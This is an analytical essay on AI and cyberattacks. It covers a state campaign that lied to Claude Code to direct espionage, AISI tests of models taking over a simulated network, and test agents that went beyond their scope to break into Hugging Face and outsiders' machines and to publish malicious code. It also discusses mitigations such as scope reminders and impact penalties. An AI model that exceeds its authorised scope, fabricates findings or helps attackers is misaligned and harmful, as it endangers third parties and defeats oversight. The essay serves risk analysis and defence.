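In the best-documented case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and the spies got into a few of them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the operation's extent, banning accounts and warning victims as it went.

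People chose the targets. Claude then explored the targets' systems, looked for ways in, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. It needed a person's approval at a few points, such as before it moved from exploring to attacking and before data left the victim's network. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

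These percentages measure how much of the work the AI did. The spies did only a small share, but they chose the victims and decided to go ahead, so the operation was misuse.

The operators got Claude's help by lying to it about the purpose of the work. Anthropic later misled its own models by accident when it told them they had no internet access, and those models also attacked real organisations. A model that can't tell whom it is attacking, or doesn't check, is dangerous whether someone lies to it or misleads it by accident.

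Claude was also unreliable. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the spies had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but still concluded that less experienced and less wealthy groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. This case is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the group was professional and well funded and had built its own software to coordinate the agents. But the hacking tools were mostly free and available to anyone, which does support the conclusion.

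Google saw a similar change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, reported that attackers no longer used AI only to save time and had begun to use malware that contained AI and could change its behaviour while running. By the following May, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale".

The May report included the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working attack on a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker didn't know about. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to use the attack against many victims at once, but their own mistakes probably got in the way. AI had given them the once-scarce skill of developing such an attack, but they failed at the easier task of carrying it out.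 Google told the software's maker, which issued a fix.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The seven kinds of harm included hacking, surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic was by then much less tentative about who could carry out an attack. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company said that elaborate attacks no longer required sophisticated skills and that even lone individuals could create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

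Klonick's suspicion about OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in applies here too, since a company that announces the misuse of its model is also announcing how powerful the model is. Evidence from other companies helps a little. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle the extra work. Palo Alto Networks also has an interest, but a different one, because it sells help with that work.

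### The Binance theft and how much AI mattered

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers prepared for months and hijacked an AI tool.

The whole sum should not be counted as harm done with AI. The hijacked tool was Binance's own, and the security executive Ori Segal thought it was the only new thing about the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), he argued that the thieves needed no AI for the other steps.

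The second step of the misuse argument depends on how much more damage attackers do with AI than they would have done without it. North Korean hackers were already stealing enormous sums. The FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and AI had no known part in that theft. If the Binance thieves would have found another way in, AI added nothing to the loss, but if it accounts for even 1 percent of the loss, that is $63 million. Segal's argument makes it more plausible that AI added little or nothing, though the thieves may have needed it even if they used it for only one step.

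The theft also doesn't fit neatly into either kind of danger, because the thieves meant to do harm but the AI they used was working for the victim. When a company gives an agent access to its systems to do a narrow, useful job, it also gives attackers a reason to hijack that agent.

### What an attack costs now

The best evidence that AI makes attackers more capable comes from AISI's test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI had security experts review the network's design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of successful runs, and Constantin gives the typical times and costs.

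| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent, though it might not always succeed. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

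Progress had been fast. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a small company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. That network was weakly defended and, unlike Zero Energy, had a planted way in. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to go unsolved for much longer than it did.

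The Astra models also did "original and experimental security research", according to AISI, which Thesis9 quotes. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before in its simulated networks. Brumley had thought that inventing new kinds of attack set people apart from machines like Mayhem, but people have now lost at least some of that advantage.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal", which is close to Obama's missile algorithm.

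However, several conditions of the test besides the disabled safeguards matter a great deal to the price:

- Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching or responding.
- The configuration error meant that the models began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, although they had no login credentials.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search.
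- The models had no internet access.

So $168 is the cost of getting from a foothold to control of an unmonitored network. A real attacker would also have to pay for the foothold and for staying hidden, and the test doesn't measure those costs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. On the company's short tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on avoiding detection, up from 51.

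Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but had not succeeded against "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result for the same model. The head start in AISI's test may explain some of the difference, and the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the test doesn't show how much further the models could go.

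Even if a real attack costs several times as much, low prices change which victims are worth attacking. An attack pays, on average, if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt.

Suppose a thief could extort $10,000 from a small firm. If a human team charges $5,000 per attempt, the thief has to succeed at least half the time to break even. If an attempt using AI costs $168, one success in 59 attempts is enough. Small firms have always had some protection because they were hardly worth a skilled hacker's time, and AI weakens that protection. At $168 per attempt, trying once against each of 30 targets, as many as in the 2025 spying campaign, would cost about $5,000.

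### How soon anyone can have the same ability

The companies that own the strongest models can refuse customers and ban attackers, as Anthropic did with the spies. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated on 16 October 2026 that these models trail closed ones by six to seven months on hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different measures, so Epoch's slightly higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

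GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If the gap stays at six to seven months, an open model that is as good at hacking should appear in May or June 2027. It could come sooner, since the older GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy. The estimate is rough, because a gap measured on one set of tests may not carry over to another.

Open models are also much cheaper to run and have weak safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that users can easily get round them because nobody controls access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have called on organisations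 to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking AI away from people with bad intentions, and agrees.

Open models also make misuse harder to see. We know so much about the 2025 spying campaign because the spies used a closed model whose owner kept and reviewed records of its use. If they had run an open model on their own computers, the victims might have noticed the intrusions, but nobody could have estimated how much of the work AI did.

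### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws that attackers use it to find. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release models that criminals can misuse, and its investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the spying campaign. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face defended itself with an open model, so open models can help defenders as well as attackers.

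Defenders already use AI to search for flaws on a large scale. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) reports flaws in internet-connected devices that also showed how weak critical infrastructure remains. In September, Google's security subsidiary Wiz offered to scan infrastructure operators' systems for free (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*). Its scans had covered railways and hospitals, among others.

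It isn't obvious who wins when both sides have the same tool. Suppose a company's software has ten flaws and one search with the tool finds each of them with a probability of 90 percent. The company searches first and repairs whatever it finds. An attacker then searches with the same tool. If the two searches are independent, each flaw has a 10 percent chance of surviving the company's search and a 90 percent chance of turning up in the attacker's, so

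chance that the attacker finds a flaw = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 61 percent.

If the company searches twice before the attacker searches once, however, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If the tool always misses the same flaws, no matter who uses it, the attacker finds nothing that the company hasn't already repaired. Cheap searching therefore helps a defender who searches first and repairs quickly.

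Many defenders can't fix flaws quickly. Software makers can take months to write a fix, and users must then install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that the open model GLM 5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. Making a fix public a few weeks before users had it used to be a modest risk, because working out an attack from it took an expert's time.

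Ciaran Martin predicts in the title of a 2026 article that AI will help attackers much more than defenders. For the next year or two, I think that is probably too pessimistic about well-run software companies, which can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, but about right for a hospital with old machines and no security staff. In response to the Zero Energy result, Britain's NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

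### Attacks that nobody ordered, and attackers who lose control

The misuse argument is that most harm will come from people who intend it, so a few cases without a human attacker don't refute it. But people who make this argument often look for danger by asking who would want to attack, and the July 2026 intrusions do undermine that approach, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an accident with a powerful tool, and the case for bad engineering supports them. But an accident isn't misuse, and stopping every criminal from using AI wouldn't have prevented this one.

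The two dangers can also combine, because an attacker's agent may exceed its orders as a tester's does. GPT-6 Astra is one model that might. OpenAI described it as good at "respecting task boundaries", but Gooding points to independent tests in which it went beyond its scope (*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

Suppose a gang tells such an agent to steal one company's customer list. If the direct route is blocked, the agent has the same reasons as any other to go through a supplier or a hospital that shares the company's network. The gang may not have wanted this, and a spy especially would not, because breaking into a dozen extra organisations makes discovery more likely. But an extortionist has little reason to carefully limit what the agent may attack, and someone running an open model may have removed any restraint its developers trained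 into it.

Attackers have lost control of much simpler software than an AI agent. In 2017, NotPetya, a destructive program that the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It used no AI and copied itself wherever it could. An AI agent could do similar damage by choosing its own route, and its owner would be to blame for the attack even without having chosen most of the victims.

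### Comparing the two kinds of harm

For either kind of harm, the expected total is

number of attempts × chance of success × average damage.

The figures for unintended attacks are poor, and the rate at which agents attack outsiders depends on the model and the conditions. Anthropic's first review found about one case per 47,000 test runs, whereas agents in the British AISI test acted against outsiders in about one run in 12. The second rate is nearly 4,000 times the first, and this seems to be largely because AISI had given every agent internet access.

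Nobody has a complete count of attacks by people using AI. Each AI company sees only what people do with its own models, and reports only what it catches. Victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI. Developers can search the full records of their own tests, as Anthropic did, so published cases probably cover a larger share of the unintended attacks in laboratories than of the deliberate attacks outside them. Agents that companies run for their own purposes are less visible than those in laboratory tests. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case that came to light because of the bill.

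The misuse argument is most convincing about the size of the damage. Suppose there are 100 organisations, of which 99 would lose $10,000 in a break-in and one would lose $10 million. An agent that breaks into one at random causes an average loss of about $110,000. A thief who knows which organisation has the most to lose would choose that one and cause a loss about 91 times as large.

The real difference is probably smaller. Valuable targets tend to have better defences, and attackers want to make money or learn secrets, which isn't the same as doing the most damage. Agents also have reasons for choosing their victims. The agents that went to Hugging Face did so because it stored things that many people used, and an agent looking for credentials or useful data will tend to end up at companies like that.

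The recorded losses still suggest that people using AI to attack are the main danger. The unintended attacks of 2026 led mostly to stolen data, exposed credentials and extensive cleanup. Among the deliberate attackers, the spies of 2025 got into government agencies and large companies, and the Binance thieves took billions. But one theft makes up nearly all of the known financial loss, and its connection with AI is disputed. Without it, the record consists mostly of attacks that failed or whose cost nobody has published.

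Intent also affects how long an attack lasts. When OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing, it shut them down and helped the victim. A thief whose attack is working carries on, and one who gets locked out tries again elsewhere. But police can arrest a thief and governments can threaten a hostile state, while the OpenAI agents ignored even a warning that their attempts would fail.

On this evidence, people using AI to attack have probably done more harm so far than agents acting on their own, and cheap open models make it likely that they will also do more in 2027. This judgement applies to typical years. If an unintended attack happened once every 20 years and caused 20 times the damage that misuse does in a year, the two would do equal harm on average. A single summer of incidents is far too short a record to rule out such an attack.

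## Whether a break-in could cause a catastrophe

To do twenty times a normal year's damage, an attack would have to reach something more dangerous than a company's source code. A catastrophe, as opposed to an expensive incident, kills large numbers of people or does damage that takes a country years to repair. A break-in can cause one only if four things are true:

1. The intruder can reach the system, directly or through other machines.
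2. Access gives real command over something dangerous, such as a weapon or a chemical plant, and not just information about it.
3. No person or independent device stands between the command and the harm. A mechanical valve that opens under high pressure, whatever the computer is doing, is one such device.
4. The damage spreads by itself or can't be undone.

Most break-ins fail the second condition. A thief who has copied a hospital's records can extort money, but doesn't control anything that could kill the patients.

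Suppose each condition holds in one break-in out of ten, independently of the others. Then only one break-in in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 break-ins is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent,

and cheap attacks make large numbers of break-ins more likely. The conditions may not be independent either. If one failure, such as a power cut, removes every safeguard at once, so that the last three conditions always hold together, the rate rises to one in 100.

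### What nuclear codes do

Barack Obama imagined an algorithm that had to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch some missiles. In the United States, those codes only prove who gave a launch order. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, the president carries a card with codes that identify the president to officers at the Pentagon. The president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Military staff then send an encoded order to the crews, who check that it is authentic. At a land-based missile site, two officers have to act together to launch.

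An algorithm with the launch codes could forge an order, but several trained people would still have to accept the order and act on it. So the example mostly fails the second and third conditions. It fully meets the fourth, because nobody can recall a missile after launch and the target country may fire back.

The first condition is harder to judge, since governments keep the details secret. In 2016, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, brought together former officials, military leaders and nuclear experts to study it. NTI's report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), argues that nobody can assume a system with digital parts, even a nuclear one, is free of intruders. Malicious code could get into components during manufacture, and nuclear forces depend on things that defence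 officials don't control, such as the electricity grid.

Even so, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer considered a forged launch order "less credible than other scenarios", though they thought the risk might grow. They wrote this when no AI agent could take over a well-defended network by itself. Agents have since weakened the first barrier, at least in tests, but the officers and crews remain a barrier.

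NTI's group also considered a scenario in which hackers disable a base's security systems and someone steals a weapon. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, Incirlik air base, which stored American nuclear weapons, lost power, and the authorities detained its Turkish commander. Because software can't carry a bomb away, this scenario needs people at the base who want the weapon, so it belongs with misuse.

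### Why false warnings worry specialists more

In a set of slides titled *Hacking The Bomb*, the political scientist Andrew Futter asks whether hackers could cause a launch, and then whether they could trick the people in charge into a fatal decision. Obama's example combines the two questions. The introduction to Futter's book of the same name (Futter, 2018) is called "War games redux?", which recalls the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games connects to a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. Officers see the simulated Soviet attack on their screens and nearly retaliate. The computer also comes close to launching missiles by itself, which is possible only because the military has replaced the missile crews, some of whom had refused to fire in a drill.

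Obama's example is unlikely because a forged order has to get past the people in the chain of command. Those people give little protection against a false warning, because they would believe that their country was under attack and launch the missiles themselves.

False warnings have happened without hackers. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American warning systems to show missiles heading for the United States, and staff had only minutes to find out that the warning was false. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet system to show five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. These errors were accidental, so nobody had tried to make them convincing. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think someone could cause a similar alarm deliberately, most plausibly a third party rather than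 one of the two nuclear powers.

The first of their four scenarios takes place during a crisis, and some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a serious false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 100, the chance that the alarm is real becomes

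(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91 percent.

If officers knew that an intruder had made false alarms ten times as likely, they should lower that figure to 50 percent, but they have no reason to lower it if the intruder stays hidden. Officers who learn to distrust their screens may ignore a real attack, which is why NTI also worries about countries losing confidence in their own nuclear forces.

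Corrupted communications make this worse. In 2010, a hardware failure cut off contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. The failure caused no harm, but in a crisis, commanders might have mistaken it for the start of an attack. In another NTI scenario, Russian officers see a doubtful warning and try to call their American counterparts, but can't get through.

An intruder could cause this kind of alarm without any interest in nuclear weapons. Some military satellites serve both ordinary and nuclear forces, so a country may take any attack on them, intended or not, for an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that finding malicious code in a command system during a conflict could itself make a launch more likely. Defenders might be unable to tell an agent searching such a network for one file from one preparing an attack. A president might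 have only minutes to work out who was behind an intrusion, while Hugging Face didn't learn whose agents had broken into its servers until about a week after shutting them out.

This seems the most plausible way for a narrow goal to contribute to a nuclear catastrophe, though it would require a crisis, an intrusion in the wrong place and a bad decision at about the same time.

### AI in the warning systems themselves

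AI can also affect these decisions without any break-in. In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large amounts of data, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

Some uses of AI could make false alarms rarer. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software meant to tell missiles from other objects by their speed, shape and altitude, and suggests that AI could detect faulty sensors. People still interpret the warnings, and judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

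Other specialists worry about how AI affects the people making decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could start one by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. A commander under pressure might choose from an algorithm's list of responses without considering any others.

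In 1983, it helped that Petrov doubted his equipment. A system with fewer false alarms would deserve more trust, but the officers using it might lose the habit of doubting it, which could make each false alarm more dangerous.

### What governments have promised about human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

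The sentence covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. An American president who launched missiles because of a forged warning would still have made the decision. The United States made a broader promise in May 2026, when the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" both "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires a person to select the target and authorise the attack. A person who is only "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but doesn't have to approve it.

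In December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further with its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command and communications systems and names shorter response times as a danger. It passed by 118 votes to 9, after a committee vote of 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), every state with nuclear weapons abstained or voted against the resolution. So states that had themselves promised human control weren't willing to support a general demand for it.

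The United States and China continued their talks under Donald Trump, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel might help if an agent from one country accidentally entered the other's systems. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says neither government has explained how this would work.

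*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that states don't share a definition of human control. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks how much such control matters if leaders rely on AI assessments because they have no time for anything else. These promises are still useful because they keep people in the chain, and Obama's missile algorithm would have to get past them. They do much less to protect against a false warning.

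### Three programs that spread beyond their targets

People have already written software that did far more than its purpose required. None of the three best-known examples involved AI.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security and designed the program to use little of a machine's capacity. He also limited how often it could copy itself onto a machine that already had a copy, but he set the limit too loosely. Machines filled up with copies and stopped working. A rough estimate at the time was that the worm affected 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet. The court put the cost to each site at between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for stopping the worm,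 but it had clogged the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late.

The Morris worm had no destructive instructions. It caused damage because of one misjudged setting, and that damage then made repairs harder.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, had a much more specific target, the centrifuges at one uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it, though neither has confirmed this. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, even though the plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet. It also spread widely, and by late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 percent of them outside Iran.

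Those other infections did little harm beyond the cost of removing them, because Stuxnet's makers had programmed its destructive part to run only on equipment that matched the Iranian plant's. A narrow goal, such as retrieving one file, puts no such limit on what an agent might damage. It only defines what counts as success.

NotPetya had no such check. In June 2017, it spread within hours and wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others. It even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft, though it apparently came from Russia's military. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Merck lost about $870 million and Maersk up to $300 million. Nobody outside the operation knows how much of this damage its makers intended.

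NotPetya did most of its damage through the fourth condition. Because so many companies depended on their computers, it could do that damage without controlling any weapon or dangerous machine. But the companies could undo much of it. Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. During that time its staff worked by hand, and it handled only about 20 percent less cargo than usual.

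### Power grids, markets and shared software

An attack on the power grid is more likely to cause a catastrophe than most break-ins, because hospitals, water pumps and telephones all depend on electricity. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe how the hackers also jammed the power company's telephone lines so that customers couldn't report the failure. Workers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A grid without manual controls, or without staff who knew how to use them, would have been down for longer.

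The biggest blackouts show how far such a failure could spread. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and its operators didn't realise that their lines were failing. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for up to four days, though no one had attacked the grid. An intruder who accidentally caused a similar failure would have met the first, second and fourth conditions, and the operators couldn't have acted as a safeguard without their alarms.

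Earlier that year, a worm called Slammer had got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station, also in Ohio, though nobody had aimed it there. For five hours, operators couldn't see a display of safety information about the reactor. But the reactor was already shut down for other reasons, and a backup that didn't depend on the network kept working.

Some damage in finance, Obama's other example, can be undone, unlike the damage from a missile strike. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent, and most of the fall happened within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one market stopped the fall, prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. But the cancellations depended on accurate records of who had traded what. An attack that corrupted those records and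 their backups would be much harder to reverse.

A single mistake may spread most easily through software that many organisations share. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike fixed the update in just over an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

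This path matters most for unintended attacks because an agent can have an ordinary reason to take it, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package. Only 15 outside systems ran that code, compared with 8.5 million for CrowdStrike's update, partly because few people had a reason to install an unknown package. In the British government's test, Mythos 5 targeted a project that already had users, so malicious code there could have spread further.

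### Why the 2026 incidents did so little damage

Compared with NotPetya or the 2003 blackout, the 2026 incidents did little harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

The agents clearly met the first condition, but the second held only in part. One agent had enough access to delete Hugging Face's working machines. Doing so would have disrupted many customers but wouldn't have endangered lives. In other cases people blocked the agents, such as the volunteer who refused the malicious code in the British test.

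The agents were also only looking for ways to pass their tests, not for anything dangerous. An agent with a similar task that led it through a power company's systems might do more harm with no worse intentions. The harm was limited partly by luck, and a growing number of agents work on other people's systems.

On the fourth condition, the agents were less dangerous than worms because they were easier to stop. A worm runs on its victims' computers, so nobody can switch off all the copies at once. The agents' models ran on computers that AI companies owned or testers controlled, and when OpenAI and the British institute stopped their tests, the agents stopped too. But an agent that copied an open-weight model onto machines it had broken into could keep running after its owner tried to stop it. Most victims don't have the expensive hardware that the most capable open models need, but cloud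 companies and AI developers do.

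## What reduces each danger

Switching agents off works only for whoever controls the computers they run on. Other remedies also help with only some dangers, because the dangers have different sources: agents that take routes nobody intended, testers who leave something open, and people who attack on purpose.

A statement of scope can keep a tester's agent away from a hospital's network. It does nothing against a hostile user, because a thief who writes the agent's instructions can simply put the hospital in scope. Roughly, the main measures compare like this:

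| Measure | Unintended routes | Careless testing | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the scope | Helps, but wears off | Makes up for some mistakes | No help |
| Solvable tasks and a way to quit | Removes much of the incentive | Fixes a common mistake | No help |
| Isolation | Limits the damage | Main remedy | No help |
| Live monitoring | Can stop a run | Can reveal a mistake early | Works only on models that a company hosts |
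| Restricting access to strong models | Little help | Little help | Buys time |
| Removing attack material from training | Makes the agent less skilled | Little help | Some help |
| Reporting and liability | Works through the developer | Gives testers a reason to take care | Little effect on criminals |

### Telling an agent where to stop

A reminder of the scope works well, but only briefly. In the replays described earlier, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but 40 percent of the time after three more turns. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

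The software around an agent could repeat the reminder before every command. But Anthropic inserted it only once, and a reminder that appears 1,800 times in a run may become less effective.

The wording of the model's instructions also matters. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if the isolation fails. The second was false in all four of Anthropic's incidents and gave the models a reason to think the real internet was simulated.

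OpenAI reported a much larger effect from the instructions and software in its commercial products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, these could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the rate with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives to research models. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

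About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The same reduction would have left about seven. That would have been a large improvement, but it might not have prevented the break-in, because a single agent found the 14 credentials that the others then used.

### Giving an agent a way to quit

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable before they run it. This is sensible but hard to do for the most difficult tasks. OpenAI could have dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved, but some of those are probably solvable and very hard, which makes them the tasks that would reveal a new ability.

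A task can also become impossible after it starts. The early version of Opus 4.6 cut its target off from the network, and the research model's target shut down after 24 hours. Checking beforehand whether the tasks were possible would not have caught either problem.

An agent needs a working way to quit. Opus 4.6 had a command for ending its task and used it as soon as it realised that the target was out of reach, but the test software was misconfigured and the run continued. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. An exit also works best when offered early. The research model always took it just after losing its target, but much less often once it had begun to debate whether the internet was real.

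Developers can train models to use such an exit. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic tested a similar idea by resuming Mythos 5's training from a midpoint with a wider set of tasks that teach limits. It then scored biased reasoning in simulations from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 2.8 after the extra tasks and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

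This training may make a model give up too easily. Anthropic had weak evidence of this when it left the tasks out of Mythos 5, but it now doubts that the tasks were the cause.

Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough as models improve. He thinks developers have to fix the training itself but don't know how. Anthropic's result suggests that they know part of the answer, though a score of 2.8 in a simulation is far from a guarantee.

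### Charging for side effects

Some researchers have looked for protection that doesn't depend on a model's good habits. One idea is to make side effects cost the agent something. Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way. The agent would maximise

task score − λ × impact,

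where λ sets the price of one unit of impact. In the earlier penalty example, leaving the scope raised the chance of success by 0.55. If breaking into an outsider's machine counts as one unit, any λ above 0.55 makes it a bad bargain. The agent pays this price in its own planning, so the deterrent doesn't depend on anyone catching it.

Penalizing an agent for its impact requires someone to define impact. If it means changes to other people's computers, the agent can copy a company's private code without penalty, because copying changes nothing. If it means any difference from what would have happened otherwise, the agent is penalized for the electricity it uses and the log entries it creates. It would then have a reason to delete those entries afterwards, since that brings the world closer to how it would have been otherwise.

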